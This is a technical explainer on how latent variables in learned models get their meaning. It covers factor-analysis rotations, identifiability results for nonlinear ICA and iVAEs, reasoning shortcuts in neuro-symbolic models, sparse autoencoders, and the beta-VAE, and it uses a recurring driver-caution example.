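# Interpretable latent variables in learned models: meanings imposed by experts and structure learned from data

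## What a latent variable is and how it comes to have a meaning

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that a model infers or computes from observable data. In testing, for example, a teacher sees a pupil's answers but not the pupil's ability. A psychologist therefore treats ability as a hidden number that makes correct answers more or less likely, and estimates it from the answers. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) traces this method to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence and illustrates it with two imaginary siblings and the test item "2 + 2". John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average, has a 0.70 probability of answering correctly. His sister Jane, who is one standard deviation above average, has a probability of 0.99. The psychologist chooses the form of the response function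 that links each level of intelligence to a probability of answering correctly.

One answer tells a psychologist little about John. A whole test tells more, because a shared cause leaves a pattern: pupils who get one item right tend to get the others right too. If ability explains all of that tendency, then among pupils of equal ability the answer to one item carries no news about the answer to the next. Psychologists call this local independence. With $\eta$ for ability and $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ for the answers, they write it as

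$$P(Y_1, \dots, Y_K \mid \eta) = P(Y_1 \mid \eta)\, P(Y_2 \mid \eta) \cdots P(Y_K \mid \eta).$$

Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, prefers a looser definition, under which a variable is latent whenever the data set holds no value for it. Temperature was latent in this sense until somebody built an accurate thermometer. He also distinguishes the variable in the model from the property in the person, which the variable represents, possibly poorly.

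A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. The thousands of intermediate results between input and output are latent variables. Suppose engineers train a driving model on recordings of many human drivers. For each driver, the model computes a few numbers and combines them with the road scene to choose steering and acceleration. The engineers call one of these numbers, $z$, "caution". Such a name is appealing because driving depends on states that no sensor records, such as aggression and intent. Morton (2017) starts from this observation in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*.

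Unlike John's ability, $z$ has an exact value that any engineer can print, but that value doesn't show what $z$ means. It helps to distinguish the latent variable from a factor and a concept. A factor is a property that varies in the data whether or not any model represents it, such as the gap drivers leave to the car in front. A concept is an idea that people can name and recognise in new cases, such as caution in a stranger's driving. The latent variable is the number $z$, which somebody has to connect to the factor and the concept.

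### Encoders, dictionaries and policies

An encoder computes latent variables from data, and a decoder computes the data back from the latent variables. Together they form an autoencoder:

$$z = \mathrm{encoder}(x), \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{decoder}(z), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ might be ten seconds of a car's recorded motion, written as a list of numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. A designer who makes $z$ much shorter than $x$ forces the network to compress, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. The loss measures only reconstruction, so a number in $z$ that resembles caution lowers the loss only to the extent that it helps to reconstruct the motion.

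The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set it out as follows. The designer first assumes a distribution $p(z)$ for the latent variables before any data come in, usually a plain bell curve for each. For a given $x$, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent variable, which define a distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The decoder then assigns a probability $p(x \mid z)$ to the data. Training maximises

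$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the bell curve, and is zero only when the two coincide. The whole expression is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed the log-probability that the model gives to the data. *ECoSim* (2026), a system for generating simulated traffic, uses a VAE to describe driver behaviour because the divergence term encourages a smooth space in which similar behaviours lie close together.

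A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on a different intuition. It has a great many latent variables and lets only a few of them be active at once. In recent work the input $x$ is usually the internal activity of another, finished model, such as a language model, and the SAE rewrites that activity as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity that the SAE learned in training, and $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary typically holds many more directions than $x$ has entries. Designers keep the sum short either by adding a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ to the reconstruction loss or by setting all but the $K$ largest $z_j$ to zero. Peng and colleagues reason that all the text on the internet spans a huge number of concepts, but one sentence contains only a handful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly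 Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises that training needs no labels, only recorded activity. Training also leaves the examined model unchanged.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A latent-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, takes $z$ as an additional input, so the same agent can behave differently in the same state depending on the value of $z$. Facing a tight gap in the next lane, the driving model might merge when $z$ is low and wait when $z$ is high. A person can set $z$ by hand, a program can draw it at random, or an encoder can infer it from a recorded drive. When an encoder infers $z$, the policy is the decoder. *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (Zhan, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) describes a trajectory VAE whose reconstruction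 term is $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$, the log-probability that the policy assigns to the actions the recorded agent took.

### Who decides what the variable means

Bollen distinguishes latent variables that a researcher hypothesises before examining the data from those that a researcher derives from the analysis, and treats them as ends of a continuum. The same distinction applies in machine learning, where the continuum runs from imposed semantics, in which people fix a variable's meaning during training, to discovered structure, in which they name what training produced.

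The most direct way to impose a meaning is to label the variable. People watch recorded drives and score each one for caution, and the engineers add a term to the loss that penalises the difference between $z$ and the score. The meaning is then set before training, by whoever wrote the scoring instructions and by how the annotators interpreted them. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts and then compute their output from those predictions, work this way. Peng and colleagues point out that somebody has to know the concepts beforehand. In the original version domain experts chose them, and in some recent work language models propose them.

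Scoring drives by hand is slow, and an expert can often write the score as a short program instead. Such a program is a labelling function. One example from Zhan and colleagues takes a trajectory $\tau$ and tests whether it ended further than a threshold $c$ from where it began:

$$\lambda(\tau) = 1 \text{ if } \lVert s_{T+1} - s_1 \rVert > c, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A labelling function $\lambda$ for caution might return the average time gap to the car in front, sorted into short, medium and long. Zhan and colleagues apply $\lambda$ to new behaviour as well as old recordings. They pick a label, let the policy act under it, apply $\lambda$ to the result and count a loss whenever the two labels disagree.

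For an agent that learns by trial and error, the expert can give $z$ its meaning through a semantic reward function, which rewards the agent for behaving as the value of $z$ prescribes. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving policies, the reward at each step is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, comfort, lane position and so on. At the start of every training episode, each agent draws ten new settings, eight of them reward weights, and the policy receives all ten as part of its input. A collision weight therefore appears in both the formula that scores the agent and the agent's observations. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) comes even closer to a single "caution" variable. It has one scalar for style, which a fixed function turns into a full set of reward weights, and "Conservative", "Moderate"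 and "Aggressive" are three settings of that scalar.

With both labelling functions and rewards, the expert decides the meaning before training, but only through a proxy. An agent can satisfy the proxy without behaving as the expert intended. For example, if the reward for caution is only a penalty for collisions, a parked car gets a perfect score. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) use an encoder to infer a latent variable for each simulated road user from separate reward totals. They call for plausibility checks alongside the steering scores for this sort of reason.

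An expert can also leave $z$ without labels or rewards and fix what happens to it afterwards. Suppose the decoder for following distance is a formula instead of a free neural network:

$$\text{gap} = g_0 + z \cdot \text{speed},$$

where $g_0$ is the distance between two stationary cars. Whatever the encoder supplies as $z$, the formula treats as a time in seconds, and the way to fit the recordings is to supply the time gap that each driver keeps. The author of the formula has decided the meaning before training, and the data fill in the values. Kingma and Welling describe the general practice, in which scientists write physical laws into a model of how the data arise and treat the details they do not know as noise. They also name the cost: such models make stronger assumptions, and often err more when the assumptions are wrong. If drivers leave longer gaps in the rain and the formula has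 no term for rain, $z$ will absorb some of the weather.

The remaining possibility is to train the model first and name its latent variables afterwards. Morton makes no assumption about what a driver's latent variables mean or how many driving styles there are, and *ECoSim* learns its behaviour variable without manual annotation. *InfoGAIL* (2017) is a method for imitating demonstrations, applied to simulated highway driving. It adds a training term that favours policies whose behaviour would let an observer guess $z$. The term encourages $z$ to affect the driving but doesn't specify how. After training, an engineer can sort the drives by $z$, notice that those with the highest values keep long gaps to the car ahead, and label the variable "caution".

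An SAE has too many latent variables to do this by hand, so researchers use a language model. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, the language model receives texts on which $z_j$ is high and texts on which it is low, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A language model then marks which texts contain that concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with $z_j$. In such cases, a person or program supplies the meaning after training by naming the variable, and the name changes nothing inside the model.

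### Four claims behind one name

When the engineers print "caution: high" on a dashboard, they may be claiming several things at once. A similar ambiguity arises in neuroscience and philosophy. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects of an internal state: it may carry information about the world, the information may be useful, it may be in a usable format, and the system may use it. A slightly different division is convenient for a named latent variable.

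The weakest claim is that $z$ correlates with caution. Testing it requires a measure of caution that does not depend on $z$. Artificial data provides the cleanest measure, because the experimenter set every factor. With agents trained on rewards or labels, researchers can compare the value they gave to $z$ with the behaviour that followed; *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) does this by correlating the goal the policy received with the state it reached. In a model that is already trained, they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the labelled concept from internal activity, or look for a matching entry in a learned dictionary. The probe should be simple, because a complex one could do the processing needed to extract a concept that the model does not represent explicitly. Baker and colleagues point out that the retina's signals already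 contain an object's identity, but that making it explicit takes a lot of further processing.

A second claim is that $z$ contains nothing besides caution. Suppose most of the cautious driving in the recordings took place in towns. Then $z$ could correlate very well with caution and still be partly a detector of towns. Social scientists check for both problems when they validate a test: convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things do not correlate strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to AI benchmarks. For latent variables, proofs come first, because they establish whether the data and the model's assumptions determine the variable at all (its identifiability). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates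 the underlying difficulty: nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without observing cases where one changes and the other does not. Researchers then use experiments with known factors to measure how much else a variable tracks. In classifiers trained on concept labels, they look for leakage, which is extra information in a concept's predicted value.

Even if $z$ measures only caution, the model may not use it to control the brakes. Evidence that it does comes from interventions, such as holding the road scene constant, setting $z$ to a high value and seeing whether the car hangs back. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Intervening is easy when a policy takes $z$ as an input. In a finished language model, the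 researcher has to alter the computation midway, and a change aimed at one concept may disturb others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) therefore records several concepts, including sentiment and tense, each time it changes one variable.

The model's use of $z$ also explains what it would mean for $z$ to be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for calling an internal state a representation: it carries the information, the model uses it, and it could in principle misrepresent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects these criteria using the example of a network that gives a wrong answer because it internally treats two different inputs as the same. Likewise, if the encoder assigns a high $z$ to a reckless driver and the simulated copy of that driver then brakes early,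 an engineer can trace the bad imitation to a mistake about caution. If $z$ did not affect braking, it would only be a bad correlate of caution.

The last claim concerns people. The engineers may mean a gap of two seconds or more, while a passenger who reads "caution: high" expects the car to slow down near a school. No measurement inside the network can settle that, so it takes tests with human readers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how a name can go wrong unnoticed: a group of texts that belong together only because of shared vocabulary may still receive a confident name, and a language model acting as judge may approve it, although no person would have arrived at the concept. The study therefore goes back to the evidence behind each name. For a concept $c$ it ranks words $w$ by

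$$\mathrm{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

which is how much more often a word occurs in texts assigned to the concept than in texts generally. The test is whether a reader who has only such words can recover a meaningful name, and whether the machine's label fits the evidence at least as well as the names that people write independently.

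## What data alone can and cannot determine

Suppose that two properties of drivers, caution and skill, shape everything a car's sensors record, and that nobody has scored either one. An engineer wants to recover both from the recordings. The simplest version of this problem is factor analysis, the method psychologists use to estimate abilities from test scores. It treats each observation as a weighted sum of the latent variables:

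$$x = Az, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $z_1$ is caution and $z_2$ is skill. They are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix $A$ holds the weights. (Real factor models add noise to each observation, which doesn't affect the argument.) Let the first observation, following distance, be $3z_1 + z_2$, and the second, smoothness of steering, be $z_1 + 2z_2$. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

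$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The new variables are the sum and difference of the two old ones, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Each still has variance $\tfrac12(1+1) = 1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair satisfies every assumption the engineer made about the old pair. Only the weights change. Following distance becomes $(4z_1' - 2z_2')/\sqrt2$, and smoothness becomes $(3z_1' + z_2')/\sqrt2$.

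A driver who is one standard deviation above average in both caution and skill is $(1, 1)$ in the original model and $(1.41, 0)$ in the rotated model. Both models give this driver a following distance of 4 and a smoothness of 3. They also agree for every other driver, so more recordings won't help the engineer choose between them. But $z_1'$ has a correlation of only 0.71 with caution, and the same correlation with skill. If the engineer names it "caution", half of its variance will still come from skill.

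Rotating the latent variables by any other angle fits the data as well as rotating them by 45 degrees. If the engineer also allows the latent variables to correlate, any invertible matrix $T$ can replace the rotation, because $Az = (AT^{-1})(Tz)$.

The engineer cannot rule out the rotated variables partly because caution and skill follow bell curves. If each were instead spread evenly between two limits, a plot of all drivers would fill a square, and the 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond. At the tip of a diamond, one variable is extreme and the other has to be near its middle value, so the rotated variables are no longer independent and the engineer can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this loss of independence to rule out rotations. Comon proved in 1994 that if the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and the observations are weighted sums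 of them, the data determine them up to order, sign and scale.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Neural networks mix their latent variables in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that ICA's guarantee fails if the function that turns latent variables into observations may be any invertible nonlinear function. Even when the latent variables are independent, the observations do not in general determine them.

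Requiring latent variables to be independent is not enough to identify the ones that produced the data. Suppose an engineer records each driver's following distance and speed, then replaces the distance with its percentile among all drivers and the speed with its percentile among drivers who keep the same distance. The two percentiles are independent, because at any distance a tenth of the drivers are in the slowest tenth for that distance. The engineer can also reconstruct both recordings exactly from them. The percentiles therefore qualify as independent latent variables, regardless of how the drivers' caution and skill produced the recordings. Starting with speed instead gives a different pair that also qualifies.

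Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, meaning that each latent variable tracks only one factor. They showed that for two or more latent variables whose joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but a small change in any entry of $z$ changes every entry of $f(z)$ (except possibly on a set of probability zero).

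The proof turns every such case into a rotation. A function $g$ converts each latent variable to its percentile, and a function $h$ converts the percentile to the matching point on a standard bell curve. The variables are now independent Gaussians, so a rotation or reflection $R$ leaves their distribution unchanged. Locatello and colleagues choose an $R$ without zero entries, so that it mixes everything with everything, and then undo the two conversions:

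$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ R \circ h \circ g.$$

For example, a driver at the 84th percentile for caution and the 50th for skill has values of 1 and 0 on the bell curves. The 45-degree rotation changes these to 0.71 and −0.71, which are the 76th and 24th percentiles. A driver at the 50th percentile for both caution and skill is also at the 50th percentile on both new variables. So two drivers who differ only in caution differ on both new variables.

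A decoder that works with $z$ can also work with $f(z)$ if it first applies $f^{-1}$. The two models generate the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot distinguish them. If the latent variables it learns are disentangled with respect to $z$, they are entangled with respect to $f(z)$. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this remains true with infinite data.

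The theorem covers arbitrary data and models, but real problems may be easier. A designer can build a preference for some solutions, called an inductive bias, into the model or its training. The formula $\text{gap} = g_0 + z \cdot \text{speed}$ is an extreme example, since it rules out any decoder that starts by undoing $f$. Locatello and colleagues argue that such a preference must single out particular solutions, and that those solutions must match how the data arose. The data can't confirm that match. Some models may still reach the right solution on their own, as the *Commentary* points out, and Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how often that happens.

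### Adding an observed variable

A standard VAE has the rotation problem too, because it usually assumes the same round bell curve for the latent variables of every data point. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, show that any prior that is the same for all data points leaves the latent variables undetermined. Their alternative, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), uses a further observed variable $u$, such as a class label, the time or the previous observation, and lets the prior depend on it:

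$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u).$$

For example, let $u$ be the type of road. Suppose that drivers' caution has variance 4 in towns and their skill has variance 1, that these variances are swapped on motorways, and that caution and skill are independent on each type of road. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the new variables is half the difference between the old variances, which is −1.5 in towns and +1.5 on motorways, giving correlations of −0.6 and +0.6. In a pooled data set with equal numbers of each, these cancel and the rotated variables appear uncorrelated. But an engineer who knows the type of road can see that they are not independent in either setting, and can reject them.

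The exact result needs more than two types of road. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ never maps two different values of $z$ to the same point and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$ and satisfies a mild technical condition. They also assume that each of the $n$ latent variables has a density of the form

$$p(z_i \mid u) \propto Q_i(z_i) \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{i,j}(z_i)\, \lambda_{i,j}(u)\Big].$$

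The functions $T_{i,j}$ are fixed, differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent, while the parameters $\lambda_{i,j}$ change with $u$. For a bell curve whose mean and variance both change, $k = 2$, and the two functions are $z$ and $z^2$. Finally, $u$ has to change the parameters in enough different ways. There must be $nk + 1$ values of $u$ for which the matrix

$$L = \big(\lambda(u_1) - \lambda(u_0), \; \dots, \; \lambda(u_{nk}) - \lambda(u_0)\big)$$

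is invertible. With two latent variables and $k = 2$, that means at least five types of road, none of which merely repeats a combination of the others' effects.

Under these conditions, any two models that fit the data perfectly agree on the functions $T(z)$ up to an invertible linear map and a constant, which still allows the latent variables to be mixed. Given some additional smoothness, Khemakhem and colleagues rule out mixing in two cases: when $k \geq 2$, and when $k = 1$ and $T$ is not monotonic. An example of the second case is $T(z) = z^2$, which describes a bell curve that changes only in width. The recovered variables may still come in a different order, and each may be a stretched or bent version of the original, but these differences are harmless. If the latent variables follow bell curves and $u$ changes only their means, however, the rotation problem returns, because the data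 then consist of round clouds in different places, and a rotation turns them into other round clouds.

In a test with artificial data, Khemakhem and colleagues generated five latent variables over 40 segments of 1,000 samples and used the segment as $u$. The iVAE's variables matched the true ones with an average correlation above 0.95. A standard VAE and two variants intended to encourage disentanglement failed to recover them. Since the experimenters generated the data to satisfy the theorem's conditions, the test shows that training can find the solution when it is unique. It gives little evidence about real recordings, because nobody can check directly whether they meet those conditions. The theorem also doesn't apply to discrete observations such as text, because Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in that part of their proof after publication and withdrew the claim.

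Even in the ideal case, the engineer gets a list of variables without names. Caution might be the first variable in one training run and the second in another, with its direction reversed so that high values mean reckless driving. Somebody still has to compare the variables with scored drives, or look at examples, to find out which one is caution. There may also be no single variable for caution. If the drivers really differ in reaction time and eyesight, a perfect method recovers those two variables, and what people call caution is some mixture of them.

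### Rules that fit the wrong concepts

An expert might try to name the concepts by specifying how they determine the output. In neuro-symbolic predictors, a neural network predicts concepts from an image, and a logical rule written by an expert turns the concepts into a label. The training data usually include labels for the output but not for the concepts, so the concepts are latent variables that get their names from the rule.

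Imagine a car that should warn its driver whenever the indicator and the steering disagree. With $c_1$ for "indicator on" and $c_2$ for "changing lane", the rule is $y = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the concepts is true. Now suppose that the network has learned both concepts backwards:

| True $c_1$, $c_2$ | Correct warning | Predicted $c_1$, $c_2$ | Computed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
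| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The warnings are all correct, even though every concept is wrong. The table lists all possible cases, so no further example could reveal the mistake.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut: a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. They also show how to count such solutions. Write $\beta$ for the rule and $\alpha$ for a function from the true concepts $g$ to the predicted ones. If the concepts and some irrelevant style determine each input, if the input in turn reveals them, and if the rule gives one label for each combination of concepts, then the number of perfect solutions is

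$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}.$$

In the warning example, $\alpha$ can send each of the four true combinations to either of the two that have the same label. That makes $2^4 = 16$ perfect solutions, of which 15 are wrong.

Models learn these solutions in practice. Marconato and colleagues tested three methods on the XOR rule with three concepts, where the label is 1 if an odd number of them are true. They collected 30 models per method that fit the labels almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. On a second task, adding two handwritten digits, 97, 83 and 100 percent of the models from the three methods had learned one. Both training sets contained every combination of concepts.

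When Marconato and colleagues forced the models to be disentangled, so that each predicted concept could depend only on its own true concept, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks. One way to do this, they note, is to predict every concept with the same network. Such a network can't satisfy the three-concept rule by negating every concept, because that changes an odd count to an even one and gives the wrong label. With only two concepts, negating both leaves the label unchanged, so using a shared network would fail on the warning system.

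It also failed when the training data were incomplete. In one experiment the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and one of the disentangled methods reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here from 0 to 100) of 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. Labels for some of the concepts did not solve the problem on their own. Combined with two further training terms, they raised the digit score to 96.2 and 98.5 for two methods but only to 47.2 for the third.

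In a different experiment, adding a second rule about the same digits worked much better. Models that learned only to add scored about zero on the digits, while models that learned to add and multiply scored above 98 with all three methods. A second rule eliminates solutions that fit only the first, but other wrong solutions may remain. If the car also had a light for "indicator on and changing lane", the network could no longer negate both concepts. It could still confuse having only the indicator on with only changing lane, which leaves four solutions that fit the rules perfectly, three of them wrong.

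Marconato and colleagues also used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. A model trained on the actions and the rules scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Here the rules did much less to determine the concepts' meanings than direct labels did.

A wrong concept can stay harmless until someone reuses it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The car can follow this rule perfectly even if its "red light" variable responds to both pedestrians and red lights. But if an engineer then lets the car ignore red lights in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, it will drive on even when pedestrians are present, because it has classed them as red lights.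 Test accuracy on the original task doesn't reveal this error, and the overview describes preventing it with few resources and without extensive concept labels as an open problem.

Checking in advance whether a rule allows shortcuts is also hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but no known efficient procedure can certify for every set of rules that there are none.

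### When the labels overlap

Labelling each concept directly avoids these shortcuts, but it raises another problem when the labels are correlated. Suppose annotators have scored every drive for caution and courtesy, and the two scores correlate at 0.8. The engineers want one latent variable for each score and want the two variables to be separate. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) prove in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that the engineers can't fully achieve both goals.

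Łazęcka and Szczurek start from the ambiguity in factor analysis. If every invertible matrix $T$ gives an equally good set of latent variables $TZ$, the engineers may as well choose the $T$ whose latent variables best match the observed scores $Y$ (called covariates in the paper). The choice of $T$ depends on what "separate" means. The engineers could require the latent variables to be uncorrelated with each other, or they could require exclusivity, meaning that the caution variable does not correlate with the courtesy score, nor the courtesy variable with the caution score.

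With all variances set to 1, Łazęcka and Szczurek define

$$M = \big(\Sigma_{ZY}^{\top}\, \Sigma_Z^{-1}\, \Sigma_{ZY}\big)^{1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_Z$ is the covariance matrix of the latent variables and $\Sigma_{ZY}$ holds their covariances with the scores. The correlation between latent variable $p$ and its own score is then $\sqrt{(M^2)_{pp}}$ without constraints, $M_{pp}$ for uncorrelated latent variables and $1/\sqrt{(M^{-2})_{pp}}$ under exclusivity. If the latent variables contain enough information to compute both scores as weighted sums, $M^2$ is simply the correlation matrix of the scores. In the example,

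$$M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.894 & 0.447 \\ 0.447 & 0.894 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^{-2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These matrices give the following correlations:

| Requirement | With own score | With the other score | Between the latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
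| Halfway compromise | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated latent variables | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Exclusivity | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

The compromise balances the match against closeness to the uncorrelated solution, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1; the table uses $\lambda = 0.5$. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the total match always follows this order, and that all the solutions tie only when $M$ is diagonal, which here means that the scores are uncorrelated. If the latent variables contain less information about the scores, the best match falls below 1 but the order stays the same.

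Exclusivity changes the meaning of the variable as well as the strength of the match. The "caution" variable becomes

$$\tilde z_1 = \frac{\text{caution} - 0.8 \times \text{courtesy}}{0.6},$$

which measures how much more cautious a driver is than the courtesy score would predict. Consider one driver who scores 2 on both caution and courtesy, and another who scores 1 on caution and 0 on courtesy. The first is the more cautious, but gets 0.67 on the exclusive variable, while the second gets 1.67. With uncorrelated latent variables the two drivers tie at 1.49. Only the unconstrained version ranks them as the annotators did. So an engineer who says that a variable contains "caution and nothing else" has to explain what happens to the part of caution that goes along with courtesy.

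Łazęcka and Szczurek found the same order when they applied their formulas to the internal activity of three trained image models, with 20 animal classes as the covariates. This is a check that the method works on estimated correlations, but it does not establish which solution a user would find easiest to understand.

### What next-token prediction recovers

Language models learn from unlabelled text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose a theory of what this training recovers. They imagine that hidden concepts $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$, such as tense, sentiment and topic, generate both a passage $x$ and the token $y$ that follows it. Each concept has a limited set of values, and the concepts may depend on one another. The language model turns the passage into a vector $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, holds a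 vector $g(y)$ for every token, and makes $p(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. Liu and colleagues derive that

$$f(x) \approx A \begin{pmatrix} \log p(z_1 \mid x) \\ \vdots \\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x) \end{pmatrix} + b.$$

Each $\log p(z_i \mid x)$ stands for a list with one entry per value of the concept. After "Yesterday she", for instance, the past tense might have a probability of 0.98 and the present 0.01, which gives entries of −0.02 and −4.6. According to the theory, the model's internal activity is approximately a weighted sum of such entries.

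The derivation assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities of the next token, and it adds three conditions. The first, diversity, requires $m + 1$ tokens for which the differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent. It plays the same role as the iVAE's requirement that $u$ vary sufficiently. The second is that the passage leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts, so that the conditional entropy $H(z \mid x)$ approaches zero. The third is that knowing only the next token barely changes the probabilities of the concepts. The total variation distance between $p(z \mid y_i)$ and $p(z \mid y_0)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, must shrink faster than $1/|\log(1 - e^{-H(z \mid x)})|$.

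Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild. They justify the third by observing that a token usually involves few concepts and that many tokens can express the same concept. But tense, one of their own examples, seems to violate it. "Walked" points strongly to the past and "walks" to the present, so the two tokens imply very different probabilities for that concept, and the distance over all concepts together is at least as large as the distance for tense alone. The second condition is also demanding because it excludes passages that leave the topic or the sentiment open, for which a readout of the model's uncertainty would be especially useful.

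Even if all the conditions hold, the formula has the same form as $x = Az$. The researcher knows $f(x)$ but neither the matrix nor the concept probabilities, and many combinations of the two give the same $f(x)$. There may also be more concepts than entries in $f(x)$, which makes the problem harder. Liu and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, as is done in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They apply this assumption to the probabilities rather than their logarithms, because a log probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present, while a zero in a standard SAE means that it is absent.

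Sparsity can make the solution unique under ideal conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and imperfect training often break those conditions, and that several sparse solutions may then fit equally well, some capturing only noise. Similarly, two SAE training runs on the same activity can produce different dictionaries.

The theory doesn't provide names for the latent variables either. Liu and colleagues define a concept as a latent variable whose values people can interpret, so their theorem cannot show that the variables behind real text are interpretable. They evaluate the variables they extract with linear probes trained on pairs of texts that differ in one concept. This evaluation relies on human labels, because someone had to choose the concept that differs in each pair.

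## Experiments on data whose factors are known

Despite the impossibility theorem, ordinary training may find the right variables. Recordings of real drivers can't show how often it does, because nobody measured the drivers' caution and skill. Researchers therefore write a program that draws artificial pictures from settings they choose, train a model on the pictures alone, and compare the model's latent variables with the settings.

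One such data set is dSprites, which *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) uses and describes. It has 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one figure. The figures vary in shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination appears exactly once, so a figure's size is unrelated to its position. In a perfectly disentangled model, moving a figure to the right would change only one latent variable.

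### The β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE in 2017 to learn such variables without labels. It adds one number, β, to the VAE's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big).$$

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. The divergence term acts as a price on information. Suppose $z_1$ follows the figure's horizontal position closely. Its mean varies from image to image with a variance of 0.99, and its spread around that mean has a variance of only 0.01. The average divergence from the standard bell curve is then

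$$\tfrac12\,(0.99 + 0.01 - 1 - \ln 0.01) \approx 2.3.$$

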